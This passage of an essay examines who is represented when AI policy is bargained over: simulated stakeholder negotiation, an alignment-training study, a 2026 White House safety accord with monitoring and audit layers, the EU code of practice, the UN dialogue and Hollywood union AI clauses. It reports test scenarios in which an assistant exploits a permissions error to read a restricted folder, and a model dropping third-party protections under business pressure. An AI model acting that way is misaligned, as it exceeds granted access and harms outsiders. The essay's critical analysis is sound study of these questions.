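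Leaving a party out of the model can change which release it recommends. In the earlier example of a quick and a slow release, a model that listed only the developer and the government would compare 50 × 50 = 2,500 with 40 × 40 = 1,600 and recommend the quick one, and nothing in its answer would show that the hospitals were missing. If the model also listed the hospitals, counted their losses and allowed payments between the parties, the three would have 40 to share after a quick release and 70 after a slow one, so it would recommend the slow one.

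The model also has to assume what happens if the simulated talks fail, because the instructions don't specify this. In the example with the safeguard, the public got 23.3 if failed talks stopped the release, but lost 50 if the developer and the government could release anyway. Two simulations with identical lists could both end in agreement and still differ by 73.3 in what the public gets.

### How training changes whose interests come first

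A model with a complete list may still favour some of the people on it. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, before and after *alignment training*, in which a developer adjusts a model to follow instructions and respect certain values.

Both versions ranked the same five stakeholders (shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability) in eight business decisions:

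- allocating a budget
- reducing costs
- setting a dividend
- relocating a facility
- choosing suppliers
- adopting a technology
- integrating an acquired company
- responding to a crisis

Each decision came with a short request from every stakeholder. When the firm had to reduce costs, for example, shareholders wanted higher margins and employees wanted no layoffs. Park collected 50 rankings per decision, or 400 for each version of the model.

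| | Before alignment training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Average rank of shareholders | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Average rank of customers | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| Distance from equal weights | 0.316 | 0.300 |

For the last row, Park gave five points to the stakeholder ranked first, four to the next and so on, then divided by 15 so that the weights added up to 1. The distance is the sum of the gaps between each stakeholder's average weight and an equal share of 0.2. A model that gave the same ranking every time would score the maximum of 0.4, and both versions scored at least three quarters of that. After training, customers had the most weight instead of shareholders, but the weights were hardly any more equal.

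Park supplied the five stakeholders, so the study doesn't show whether the model would have thought of them itself. The list also left out foreign governments and people not yet born, except perhaps under "sustainability". No ranking was objectively correct, so the change doesn't show that training made the model more or less fair. Park ran the ranking test only on these two versions of one small model, and comparing them can't separate the effect of learning to follow instructions from that of learning particular values.

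Park's other experiment bears more directly on outsiders. In each of its 20 business dilemmas, one option protected something such as safety, privacy or the welfare of third parties, and another served the company's goals. When the wording was neutral, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the protective option every time. Park then added a sentence about shareholders' interests, a financial crisis or a competitor.

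The added sentence changed GPT-5 mini's usual answer in 15 of 60 cases and Claude's in one. Answers changed most often in the dilemmas about third parties. There were only three of these dilemmas, each tested with three kinds of pressure, but GPT-5 mini switched to the company's side in seven of the nine cases and Claude in one. Neither model switched in the dilemmas about physical safety or honesty.

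Park sees inflexible models as a problem for companies, which take on a supplier's values and can't renegotiate them. Absent parties might prefer an inflexible model, provided its values protect them. A developer writing the instructions for a simulated negotiation about its own release could mention its financial difficulties, and the simulated hospitals might get worse terms as a result.

### When there is no agreement to simulate

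*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a broader argument for basing the behaviour of AI systems on agreement. The usual alternative is to have the system maximise a weighted sum of everyone's preferences. Somebody then has to choose each person's weight and compare one person's gain with another's loss. The calculation would be unmanageable for a whole society, and no developer has an incentive to build a system that is equally benevolent to everyone.

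Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that the people with a stake in each kind of AI system negotiate the standards for its role, much as drivers share rules of the road. People with very different values can often accept the same rule, even if they would never agree on how to rank every outcome. Selfish developers may accept it too, if they gain from the cooperation it makes possible.

This approach can give different parties different kinds of power. For instance, copyright holders might have a veto even if most users wanted a model to reproduce their stories. The people most at risk might have more say in judging which outputs are harmful, partly because they know more about the harm.

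Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider what to do if no agreement exists. One option is to use the standards that people *would* agree to, as in virtual bargaining. Another is to let each group run its own system. This works if the systems have little effect on outsiders, because the groups then lose only the benefits of cooperating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms others, and they hope that people will use their political power to negotiate at least minimum safety standards in those cases.

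A model that can break into hospital computers is dangerous, and running separate systems wouldn't protect the hospital in Lisbon from it. The hospital could refuse to use the model and still face attackers who had it. Virtual bargaining is also limited here, because if the developer and the hospitals have already negotiated and failed to agree, a simulation can't show that they do agree. It can only suggest what they should have accepted, as an argument for either side to consider.

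Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't expect technology to be enough. They also call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems, and conclude that if AI is to follow standards we would collectively endorse, we should "make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them".

### A model for each party

Levine and colleagues suggest a debate in which several AI models each represent a different stakeholder and a human committee accepts or rejects the outcome. Developers could then train later models on the accepted outcomes. Unlike having one model simulate every party, this gives each party its own advocate and lets people reject the result. But someone still has to choose the stakeholders and the committee. If they leave someone out, models trained on the accepted outcomes could repeat that omission in thousands of later decisions.

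The advocates also need to know what their groups want. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, point to research on the self-centredness of human negotiators and other limits on people's ability to mentally simulate a negotiation. Models may not make the same mistakes, but they learn largely from human writing, so a group that has written little gives them little to learn from.

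When the absent parties are living people, researchers can check a model's predictions by asking them. For example, they could have a model predict which release terms hospital security staff in Lisbon would accept, then ask the staff. The check should cover disagreements within the group as well as its average view, because a model that gives every hospital the same moderate opinion would miss the ones that would refuse. Levine and colleagues compared the models with their own answers, and Park compared models with one another, so neither study measured how well a model would represent a real group.

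No one can run this check on future people. Lloyd objects in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory behind virtual bargaining can't easily explain people's moral judgments about future generations or animals. Simulating the people of 2090 doesn't give them anything to trade, and the model would have to invent both their wishes and their fallback. Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* a version of the theory built around impartial deliberation. That might suit future people better, since a good reason can count in their favour even if they have nothing to offer.

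### Agreement without anyone's consent

Simulated consent binds nobody. If simulated hospitals accept a one-month delay, the real ones have promised nothing and may object on the first day.

Simulated parties also have no real veto. Their refusal stops a release only if the developer chooses to obey it. This leaves the absent public in an even weaker position than a consulted group, because nobody has asked the public for its views.

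When a real party refuses, the others can also learn something they didn't know. A hospital might reject a July release because the only engineer who can update its scanners is away until September. The instructions require a model to assume that the bargainers have perfect information, but the model can't supply a fact that nobody has given it.

The best reply is that a simulation can include people whom no meeting could. Nobody will assemble the patients of a hundred hospitals, and an AI assistant with a minute to decide can't call a meeting. The realistic alternatives in such cases are to follow a rule or to ignore the absent people. Human proxies aren't always reliable either, and some of those in Kochi sided against the later groups. A simulation also lets critics rerun the same negotiation with a longer list of parties or a different fallback.

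This reply is convincing for small, frequent decisions, but much less so for a frontier release. The GPT-5.6 talks lasted weeks, so there was time to consult some hospitals directly. Levine and colleagues themselves consider real bargaining especially important in new situations that involve many parties and require a definite agreement.

Wrongly predicting consent is also more harmful than wrongly predicting an objection. If a model predicts an objection that nobody has, the developer wastes some time asking about it, but if it predicts consent that people wouldn't give, those people may lose a protection without ever finding out. It would therefore be sensible for developers to consult the real people when a model predicts an objection, but not to treat simulated consent as permission.

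In every hard story in the tests, the correct answer was to break a rule. In one, an AI assistant uses a permissions error to read a file in an absent colleague's restricted folder because the data could win a $1 million grant. The colleague's employer might well call that unauthorised access, even if the simulated colleague had agreed to it.

A developer could use the method more safely by stopping after the first step. It could have several models list the groups a release might affect, then publish the combined list and invite anyone missing from it to come forward before the talks begin.

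## Agreements made between governments and developers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed a one-page agreement on AI safety at the White House. It is known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI, but is titled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. The text is public, so anyone can compare its terms with what groups not at the signing had asked for.

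The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text and names the signatories as Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a keynote at the company's developer conference that day.

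### Four layers of control

Each company agreed to four "layers" of control. CNA reports that officials and company representatives met again on 3 December and set dates for the layers.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Dates set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from breaking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
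| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls apply during training and deployment, and focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the promise about breaking into other systems matters because developers now connect their models to software tools and other computers, where a model can do more than write text.

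The auditor's task is to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a company sets an alarm to go off only when a model breaks into its tenth outside system. The alarm would be operating as intended even if the model had already broken into nine hospitals without setting it off. A conscientious auditor would object to that setting, but the wording doesn't require auditors to do so.

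Under the accord, the company picks the auditor, who reports to the company's board. The signatories write that the accord's four layers will give the public confidence in the technology, but none of the layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or show them to officials. The June executive order instead provided for officials to examine the models themselves, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes as a shift towards federal oversight.

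Business Standard also points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who use six different methods, which would make the results hard to compare. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Those meetings are a second negotiation, and the accord gives no one outside the companies a role in them.

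The accord covers only two of the subjects that developers and governments bargain over, safeguards and audits. Its four layers set no waiting period before a release and no rules on who may use a model, and they provide no compensation to people whom a model harms and no share of the profits to the public. The audits could still affect liability. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that they will help courts tell recklessness from an accident. That could help a hospital harmed by a model or a company with a clean audit.

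### How binding the accord is

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the news site Semafor calls it "nonbinding" in a report quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The signatories accept that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law over time, but they set no date or condition for doing so.

Trump also compared the document to a constitution. A constitution usually limits what a government may do, and the Cato Institute complains that this document doesn't. Cato argues that the companies' duties are clear, but that the text leaves open when the government may intervene, on what grounds and with which tools. The administration therefore kept its threat of export controls, and the companies kept their control over releases. They may have been able to agree on a single page partly because each side could still block the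 other.

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company that publicly promises an audit but doesn't carry it out. The Cato Institute sees this as a way to combine flexibility with enforcement. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

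It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise of "robust" controls, because companies and regulators can disagree about what counts as robust. It is much easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, so the December dates made the accord somewhat more enforceable. The date for the board committees is weaker, since the companies will only "aim" to meet it. The government would decide whether to enforce any of this. A hospital that thought a company had broken its word could complain to the FTC but couldn't make the FTC act.

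Clayton and three other officials, including FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, lead the task force that is putting the accord into practice. It first met on 15 October and has 120 days to work, until 12 February 2027. At that meeting it commissioned a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Gold (2026) first reported the announcement in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force also planned a system for developers to warn the government of break-ins and other failures. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord.

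By early December, the accord had produced a working group and a timetable, and none of the deadlines had arrived. It is too early to judge whether the four layers make any model safer.

### Groups outside the room

Several groups that had no part in the accord had already made demands about AI, or had others make demands for them:

- Some members of Congress, including Lori Trahan, wanted binding rules.
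- Critics of the customer list for GPT-5.6 wanted published criteria and a way to appeal.
- Britain had asked for an exemption when Washington restricted Anthropic's models, and the EU wanted a regular dialogue.
- IHRB wanted enforceable agreements for communities near data centres, covering local jobs and the environment.
- Employees of the AI companies wanted attention to the speed of development.

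None of the four layers meets any of these demands. The text comes closest with its remark that the commitments might one day become law.

The employees are an especially useful comparison because they work for the kind of company that signed the accord. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about how fast the industry should go. The accord sets no limit on that speed. Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Only six people from the industry signed the accord, but they were executives who could commit their companies, which the employees couldn't do.

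The accord might not have limited the pace of development even if the employees had been parties. Amodei, whom Basu describes as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, took part in the negotiations and could have refused to sign. He signed anyway, and told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

If Amodei had refused, the other five companies could have signed without him. A seat may therefore have gained him little, as it did the public in the earlier bargaining example, where the others could also go ahead anyway. The employees might have had more leverage if enough of them had threatened to stop work, because the companies can't easily build models without them. But that leverage would come from organising, so they wouldn't need a seat at the White House to use it.

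A demand may be missing from the accord because nobody in the room raised it, or because somebody raised it and lost. The president might also have invited only people he expected to sign, in which case a different guest list might have produced no accord at all. Readers can't tell from the final text what anyone gave up to reach it, but successive drafts would help to separate these explanations. Drafts of the June order, for example, revealed the cut in the testing window, which suited the developers.

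### The case for a small table

The best argument for leaving the negotiations to governments and developers is that an elected government already represents the public. Unions and consumer groups represent their members and supporters, but a president has won a national election. If every organisation with a view on AI also got a vote, people who belonged to several of them would be represented several times, while people who belonged to none would be represented only by the president.

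The companies have to take part because they control the models, so nobody else can carry out most of what an agreement requires. They also know things that officials would struggle to find out alone, such as what a model did during training. Officials who wrote the rules without them might demand a test that doesn't measure the danger or a safeguard that is easy to get around. The Cato Institute makes a related argument for letting companies choose their own auditors, who would not need a government licence. It warns that rules set in advance can be too prescriptive and harm innovation, and thinks this arrangement reduces that risk.

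A government can also win larger concessions by negotiating with several companies at once than by approaching them one at a time. Suppose an extra month of testing is worth 5 to a developer because it makes an embarrassing accident less likely. The developer loses 10 by waiting if its rivals release their models in the meantime, but only 2 if they wait too. It would refuse to wait alone, for a net loss of 5, but agree to a joint delay, for a net gain of 3.

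Finally, a few parties can agree quickly. The accord had its first task force meeting after 16 days and a timetable after 65. Every extra group with a veto would have brought its own demands. As the example of the ten hospitals showed, hidden losses and separate vetoes can easily prevent a deal that would benefit everyone. Models are already breaking into outside systems, so a modest agreement now may do more good than a better one next year.

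These arguments show that any workable agreement needs governments and developers. They give less reason to exclude everyone else, because the people who control a model can negotiate with more than one other party.

### Can the public hold the parties to account?

An election gives officials authority to negotiate, but doesn't guarantee that voters can judge how officials use that authority. To hold an official to account, people need to know what the official agreed to, connect it with the results, and have some way to respond.

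Anyone can read the accord, unlike the framework for testing models that the White House kept private in August. Information that would show whether the accord works is harder to get, because the auditors report to the companies' boards.

The accord is harder to connect with its results. The signatories declare that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". If a model later shuts down a hospital, the administration can blame the company, and the company can reply that it had all four layers in place, as it had agreed with the president. Both claims could be true, but nobody would have promised to compensate the hospital.

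Voters also have few ways to respond. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that AI was a volatile issue in the midterm elections of November 2026, but those elections were for Congress, which didn't negotiate the accord. Trump can't be elected president again. People abroad have no vote, though the accord refers to a positive future for "the American people and the world".

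Members of Congress are also elected, and they hold very different views about AI. If the participation of elected representatives makes a small negotiation acceptable, that seems to be a better argument for legislation than for an agreement between one elected official and six executives. Legislation takes longer, though, and a divided Congress may pass nothing.

Although the companies have superior knowledge, their executives may be a poor source for it. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside the company knew of the danger, but those in charge didn't act on that knowledge. This is a good reason to hear from employees and independent researchers separately, even if they have no vote.

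NDTV lists consumer protection groups, civil liberties advocates, industry and law enforcement agencies among those the task force has promised to "engage". These groups will be consulted but won't be parties to the negotiations. The list doesn't mention unions or hospitals. The Department of Labor is handling effects on workers, in a separate process from the one that deals with the developers. Workers could therefore win a retraining scheme there but couldn't offer their support in exchange for a slower release.

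### Agreements with other governments

NDTV reports that Trump's main argument against more regulation is that it would hold the United States back in its competition with China. The accord's terms therefore depended partly on China's government, which did not take part in the negotiations. If China accepted a similar limit, Trump's argument would be much weaker.

The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could make such a limit possible. The two governments are its parties, and they have agreed only to talk. Either can prevent an agreement by refusing to sign. Other countries are not parties, but a deal could determine which models reach them. They would benefit if it made dangerous releases less likely, and could lose if it divided access to the best models between two powers.

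The G7 meeting with AI executives in June 2026 brought together more governments. The G7 members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Portugal isn't a member, so the hospital in Lisbon had no national government among them, though the EU also takes part in G7 summits. The meeting put governments that depend on American models in contact with the people who make them, but it didn't bring the seven to a common position. Of the seven, only Canada and France had signed the joint declaration on AI safety when governments and companies announced it in November.

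The "Paris call for AI safety and security" is a declaration signed by six governments (Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut down their systems when things go wrong. The signatories will also disclose what frontier models can do and what risks they pose.

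The White House accord's four layers contain no promise to shut a system down and no duty to disclose its risks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord in September and the Paris call in November, so they were willing to promise more in the second agreement. The additional governments may have asked for more. But Google, Meta and the American government signed only the accord, so the stronger terms may instead have been possible because parties that would have resisted them stayed away.

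Adding parties helped if the extra governments obtained the stronger terms, but if the absence of Google, Meta and the US government made those terms possible, adding them would have weakened the text. The timing doesn't settle which explanation is right, since the companies had two more months to change their minds.

Whichever explanation is right, stronger terms protect people only from the companies that accept them. Google and Meta have not promised under the Paris call to shut down their models, so a Portuguese hospital is still exposed to those models. BetaKit notes that nobody yet knows how the signatories will enforce the call, or how well it can work without the United States and China. The declaration is still open to new signatures, and if Google and Meta join without asking for changes, it will look less likely that their absence made the stronger terms possible.

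## Negotiations that admitted workers, civil society or more states

Other talks about AI have included far more participants than the seven signatories of the White House accord. The European Union invited about a thousand participants to help with a code of practice for AI developers. The United Nations opened a dialogue on AI to every government. Hollywood unions negotiated the use of AI with the studios that employ their members. The unions could stop work, whereas participants in the EU and UN talks could mostly just speak and send comments.

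In the example with the safeguard, the public gained little from a seat in talks it couldn't block, and far more from a veto. If real negotiations work the same way, bargaining theory predicts that the unions changed the terms a good deal and the other groups much less.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's 2024 AI Act places duties on every company that provides a general-purpose AI model. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*, must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. A company can show that it meets its duties by following the code, or it can refuse to sign and show this some other way.

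The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. Applicants had to register by 25 August 2024, and the office then checked their eligibility. The European Commission (2024) counted nearly 1,000 participants at the online opening meeting, including model providers, companies that build products on other firms' models, civil society groups and academics. A separate consultation received almost 430 submissions.

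The AI Office chose independent experts to chair four working groups, and the chairs wrote each draft of the code. Participants could speak in meetings, answer the chairs' polls and send written comments, but none of them voted on the code. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission, and could reject any of them.

Model providers could do all this too, and they also had their own workshops, where they talked directly with the chairs in each drafting round. Two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this gave large technology companies privileged access. The European Commission had explained from the start that the code was mainly addressed to providers, and had promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants.

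That answer is partly convincing. Providers have to carry out whatever tests the code requires, so they know a lot about which are practical, and minutes let outsiders see what they argued. But suppose a provider tells the chairs that a test would take six months. A researcher who knows it takes six weeks can correct this only after reading the minutes, by which time the chairs may already have changed the draft. In March 2025, the European Commission (2025) announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to further discussions too, but by then only one round of drafting remained.

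### How discrimination left the required list

Many civil society groups wanted providers to assess risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from November 2024, partly met this demand. It listed six systemic risks that providers of the most capable models would have to address: cyber attacks; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; the automation of AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination.

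By the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the required list was down to four risks. Discrimination had moved to a second list, along with other risks to fundamental rights, and providers could choose whether to consider the risks on that list.

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so critics argued that the chairs were narrowing a law that elected representatives had passed. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested in a letter to the Commission. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the drafting.

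The final code, published on 10 July 2025, partly reversed the earlier change. The required list still had four risks, but providers must also look for other systemic risks their model might pose, including risks to fundamental rights. The provider decides whether a risk it finds counts as systemic, so it could follow the procedure, conclude that discrimination isn't a systemic risk of its model, and do nothing more about it under this part of the code.

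The critics got more than the third draft had offered them, without a vote. It is hard to say how much their participation mattered, because the wording of the Act and several of the people who wrote it also supported them. It is also unclear why discrimination was dropped from the required list. Providers may have argued against including it during their workshops, or the chairs may have decided that discrimination depends more on how a customer uses a model than on the model itself.

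By August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

A provider could therefore refuse to sign the code but couldn't block it. A provider that refused kept all its legal duties, and the Commission warned that firms outside the code might face closer scrutiny. The Act also allowed the Commission to impose common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. Civil society groups had no similar fallback, and the chairs carried on after Reporters Without Borders left.

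The hospital in Lisbon did better than the journalists. Cyber attacks stayed on the required list from the first draft to the last, whether or not any hospital asked for this, because governments and developers worry about them too. A group with little or no influence can still do well if the powerful parties already want the same thing.

### A dialogue open to every government

The UN General Assembly established the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, and it first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Far more countries took part than in the G7 meeting a month earlier.

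The Global Dialogue on AI Governance can't adopt rules, fund anything or delay a release. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its purpose as "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", and to facilitate open discussion. The Geneva meeting had no agreement for a government to block.

In the programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, governments spoke first, for two hours, and everyone else then had one hour on the same theme. Two hours divided equally among 163 delegations is about 44 seconds each. Later that day, the session on AI's social and economic effects ran at the same time as the one on gaps between countries, so a government with only one delegate had to miss one of them.

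Other organisations did have some influence over the themed discussions. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that, before the meeting, the organisers invited both governments and other organisations to apply to co-chair the discussions.

The main product was a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw views converging. One was that gaps in computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Countries that are behind have good reason to want money, computers or access to models, but the summary does not oblige anyone to provide them.

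UN Secretary-General António Guterres, opening the Dialogue, described AI as an experiment on our societies "without a plan, and without consent" (United Nations in Ukraine, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*). Consent means little unless people can refuse, and the Dialogue gave nobody a way to refuse.

The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 went slightly further, because it ended with a voluntary declaration that governments could endorse or reject. This power is much weaker than a veto. At the previous summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration, but dozens of other countries signed it.

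Civil society groups used both the Delhi summit and the UN Dialogue to press their case. In Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the organisers of one such effort describe their submissions to the Dialogue, made during and after the summit. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed, 180 people met in Geneva to discuss, among other things, how to get human-rights priorities into later international talks (Global Network Initiative, *Governing AI Together*, 2026).

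People who belong to no government or organisation are still missing from these meetings. One proposal would add a citizens' track to the Dialogue, in which ordinary people would discuss AI and report their conclusions. If the organisers chose them by lot, the track could include people who would never apply and couldn't afford the trip.

A citizens' track would expose governments to more views but wouldn't by itself oblige them to act. Governments could at least promise to publish a reply to each recommendation, as Welsh public bodies must when the Future Generations Commissioner makes one. Citizens would still only be consulted, but ministers would find it harder to ignore them quietly.

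The Dialogue may matter more for what governments do afterwards. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see it as a rare opportunity as other routes to international cooperation narrow. For example, governments that want access to the same model could use the meeting to arrange joint negotiations with its developer.

### What the screenwriters won in 2023

Agreements between unions and film and television studios are among the clearest examples of workers negotiating binding terms on AI. Because the studios often use systems built by other companies, the agreements regulate how the studios may use AI but don't control whether a developer releases a model.

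On 1 May 2023, the day its contract with the studios expired, the screenwriters' union set out its proposals beside the studios' replies (Writers Guild of America, 2023). The studios had rejected all three of the union's demands about AI and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

The writers began a 148-day strike the next day (DLA Piper, 2023). The table compares what they asked for with what they got.

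| Demand in May 2023 | Agreement in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI can't write or rewrite scripts | AI isn't a "writer", and its text isn't "literary material"; a studio can't require a writer to use AI for writing |
| AI text can't serve as source material | A studio may give a writer AI text, but must disclose it and can't use it to reduce the writer's pay or credit |
| Studios can't use scripts to train AI | No ban; both sides keep whatever legal rights they have |

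The second row matters most for writers' pay because it stops studios from saving on a writer's fee by having AI produce the first draft. Rewriting a screenplay normally pays less than writing one from scratch. Under the WGA (2023) agreement, a studio that hires a writer to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay must pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra that writers get when they start with no assigned material.

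Writers may also use AI if the studio consents. Instead of annual meetings, each studio agreed to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if the Guild asks, to discuss the studio's current and planned use of AI. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the clause in full.

This is unusually good evidence about the effect of power, because the writers were already part of the negotiations in May. The same union made the same demands of the same studios before and after the strike, but by September both sides had gone almost five months without a deal.

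The studios' account makes the change look smaller. In May, they said the old contract already defined a writer as a person, so AI text couldn't earn a writing credit (The Hollywood Reporter, *Writers Strike*, 2023). The labour consultancy LRI Online doubts that the AI terms were necessarily a union victory and argues that they protect studios as much as writers (*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike*, 2023).

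Studios have their own reason to want human writers, since nobody can copyright a script that AI has written alone. This may have made the concession easier to make, but it can't easily explain why the studios' position changed, because they had already pointed out the copyright problem in May, when they were offering only meetings. The old definition also doesn't settle what a studio must pay someone to rewrite an AI draft, which the new agreement does.

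The directors' union reached its own agreement in June 2023 without striking, and that agreement also confirmed that AI isn't a person and can't replace its members. This makes it harder to credit the writers' strike for such protections. But the writers had already been on strike for a month, and the studios had good reason to avoid a second strike, so the directors may have benefited from the writers' action.

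### A right to hear about training

The writers' third demand, on training, came up again in 2026. Under the new agreement, a studio that licenses scripts to an AI company must notify the Guild in writing and, if the Guild asks, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA (2026)).

The duty applies only if the studio gets paid and the licensee is an unaffiliated company training a commercial system for public use. A studio that trains its own model on its scripts, or gives them to a sister company, doesn't have to notify anyone under this clause. Even when the clause applies, the Guild can't refuse the licence and has no guaranteed share of the fee.

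The union could block the contract as a whole, but on training licences it accepted the role of a consulted group, probably because it was negotiating about much more than AI. In its summary, the WGA (2026) calls the writers' health fund a key focus of the talks and estimates that the companies will contribute $280 million in new money over four years. A negotiator who has to choose between health insurance and control over AI training may well choose health insurance. Outsiders cannot tell whether the union made that trade, or whether the studios would have refused to go further on training whatever it offered.

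The agreement lasts until May 2030, a year longer than the usual three-year term, and the union can't normally strike over its terms before then. As AI changes over those four years, the union will have to rely on meetings and on enforcing existing clauses.

### Bargaining over the next strike

Actors have a more direct problem, because a studio can use AI to make a *digital replica* of a performer's voice or appearance and have the replica speak new lines. During a strike, the studio might use the replica to keep working without the performer.

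Video-game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, reached an agreement with the game companies almost a year later. According to TRT World, Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor on the negotiating committee, said that "AI was the centerpiece of our proposal package". Over 95% of the members who voted approved the agreement.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains the main terms. An employer needs the performer's written consent to use a replica and must describe the intended use reasonably specifically, including whether the replica will generate speech live, as a chatbot does. For most uses, the employer can't obtain consent for future games when it first hires the performer. It pays for an AI voice by the line (about ten words). Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used a replica.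 This reporting makes the other terms easier to enforce, because a performer may never play the game in which the replica appears.

Performers can also suspend their consent to new AI material during a strike. Bargaining theory explains why this right is valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company and its performers have 100 to share, and that in a strike the company would lose 30 and the performers 20. Under Nash's rule, the performers get 55. If the company can keep working with replicas and lose only 10, the performers get 45, even though their own losses from a strike are the same. A clause that prevents the company from using replicas in this way protects the performers' bargaining power in every later negotiation, including those about pay.

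Film and television actors won a similar clause in 2026, this time without a strike. Producers can't use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused the work (Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026)).

The 2026 agreement also tightens the rules on *synthetics*, AI-generated characters that look like real people but aren't based on an identifiable performer. Consent rules don't help here because there is no performer who could refuse. Producers instead agreed that they don't intend to give a synthetic a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, even compared with a digital replica of a real performer. They must also notify the union and bargain with it on a fixed schedule.

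"Don't intend" and "significant" are vague, but the union can take violations to arbitration, and the arbitrator can award more than the fee a human actor would have earned. If damages were limited to that fee, a producer who replaced an actor would owe at most what it would have paid the actor, and nothing if nobody complained. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* quotes the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, as saying that the comparison with replicas greatly narrows the use of synthetics.

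The actors' union got nearly the same clause on AI training as the writers' union, with a right to notice and a meeting about licences. Both unions could strike and block the whole contract, which gave them influence but didn't win them every item, and on training they got only this weak right.

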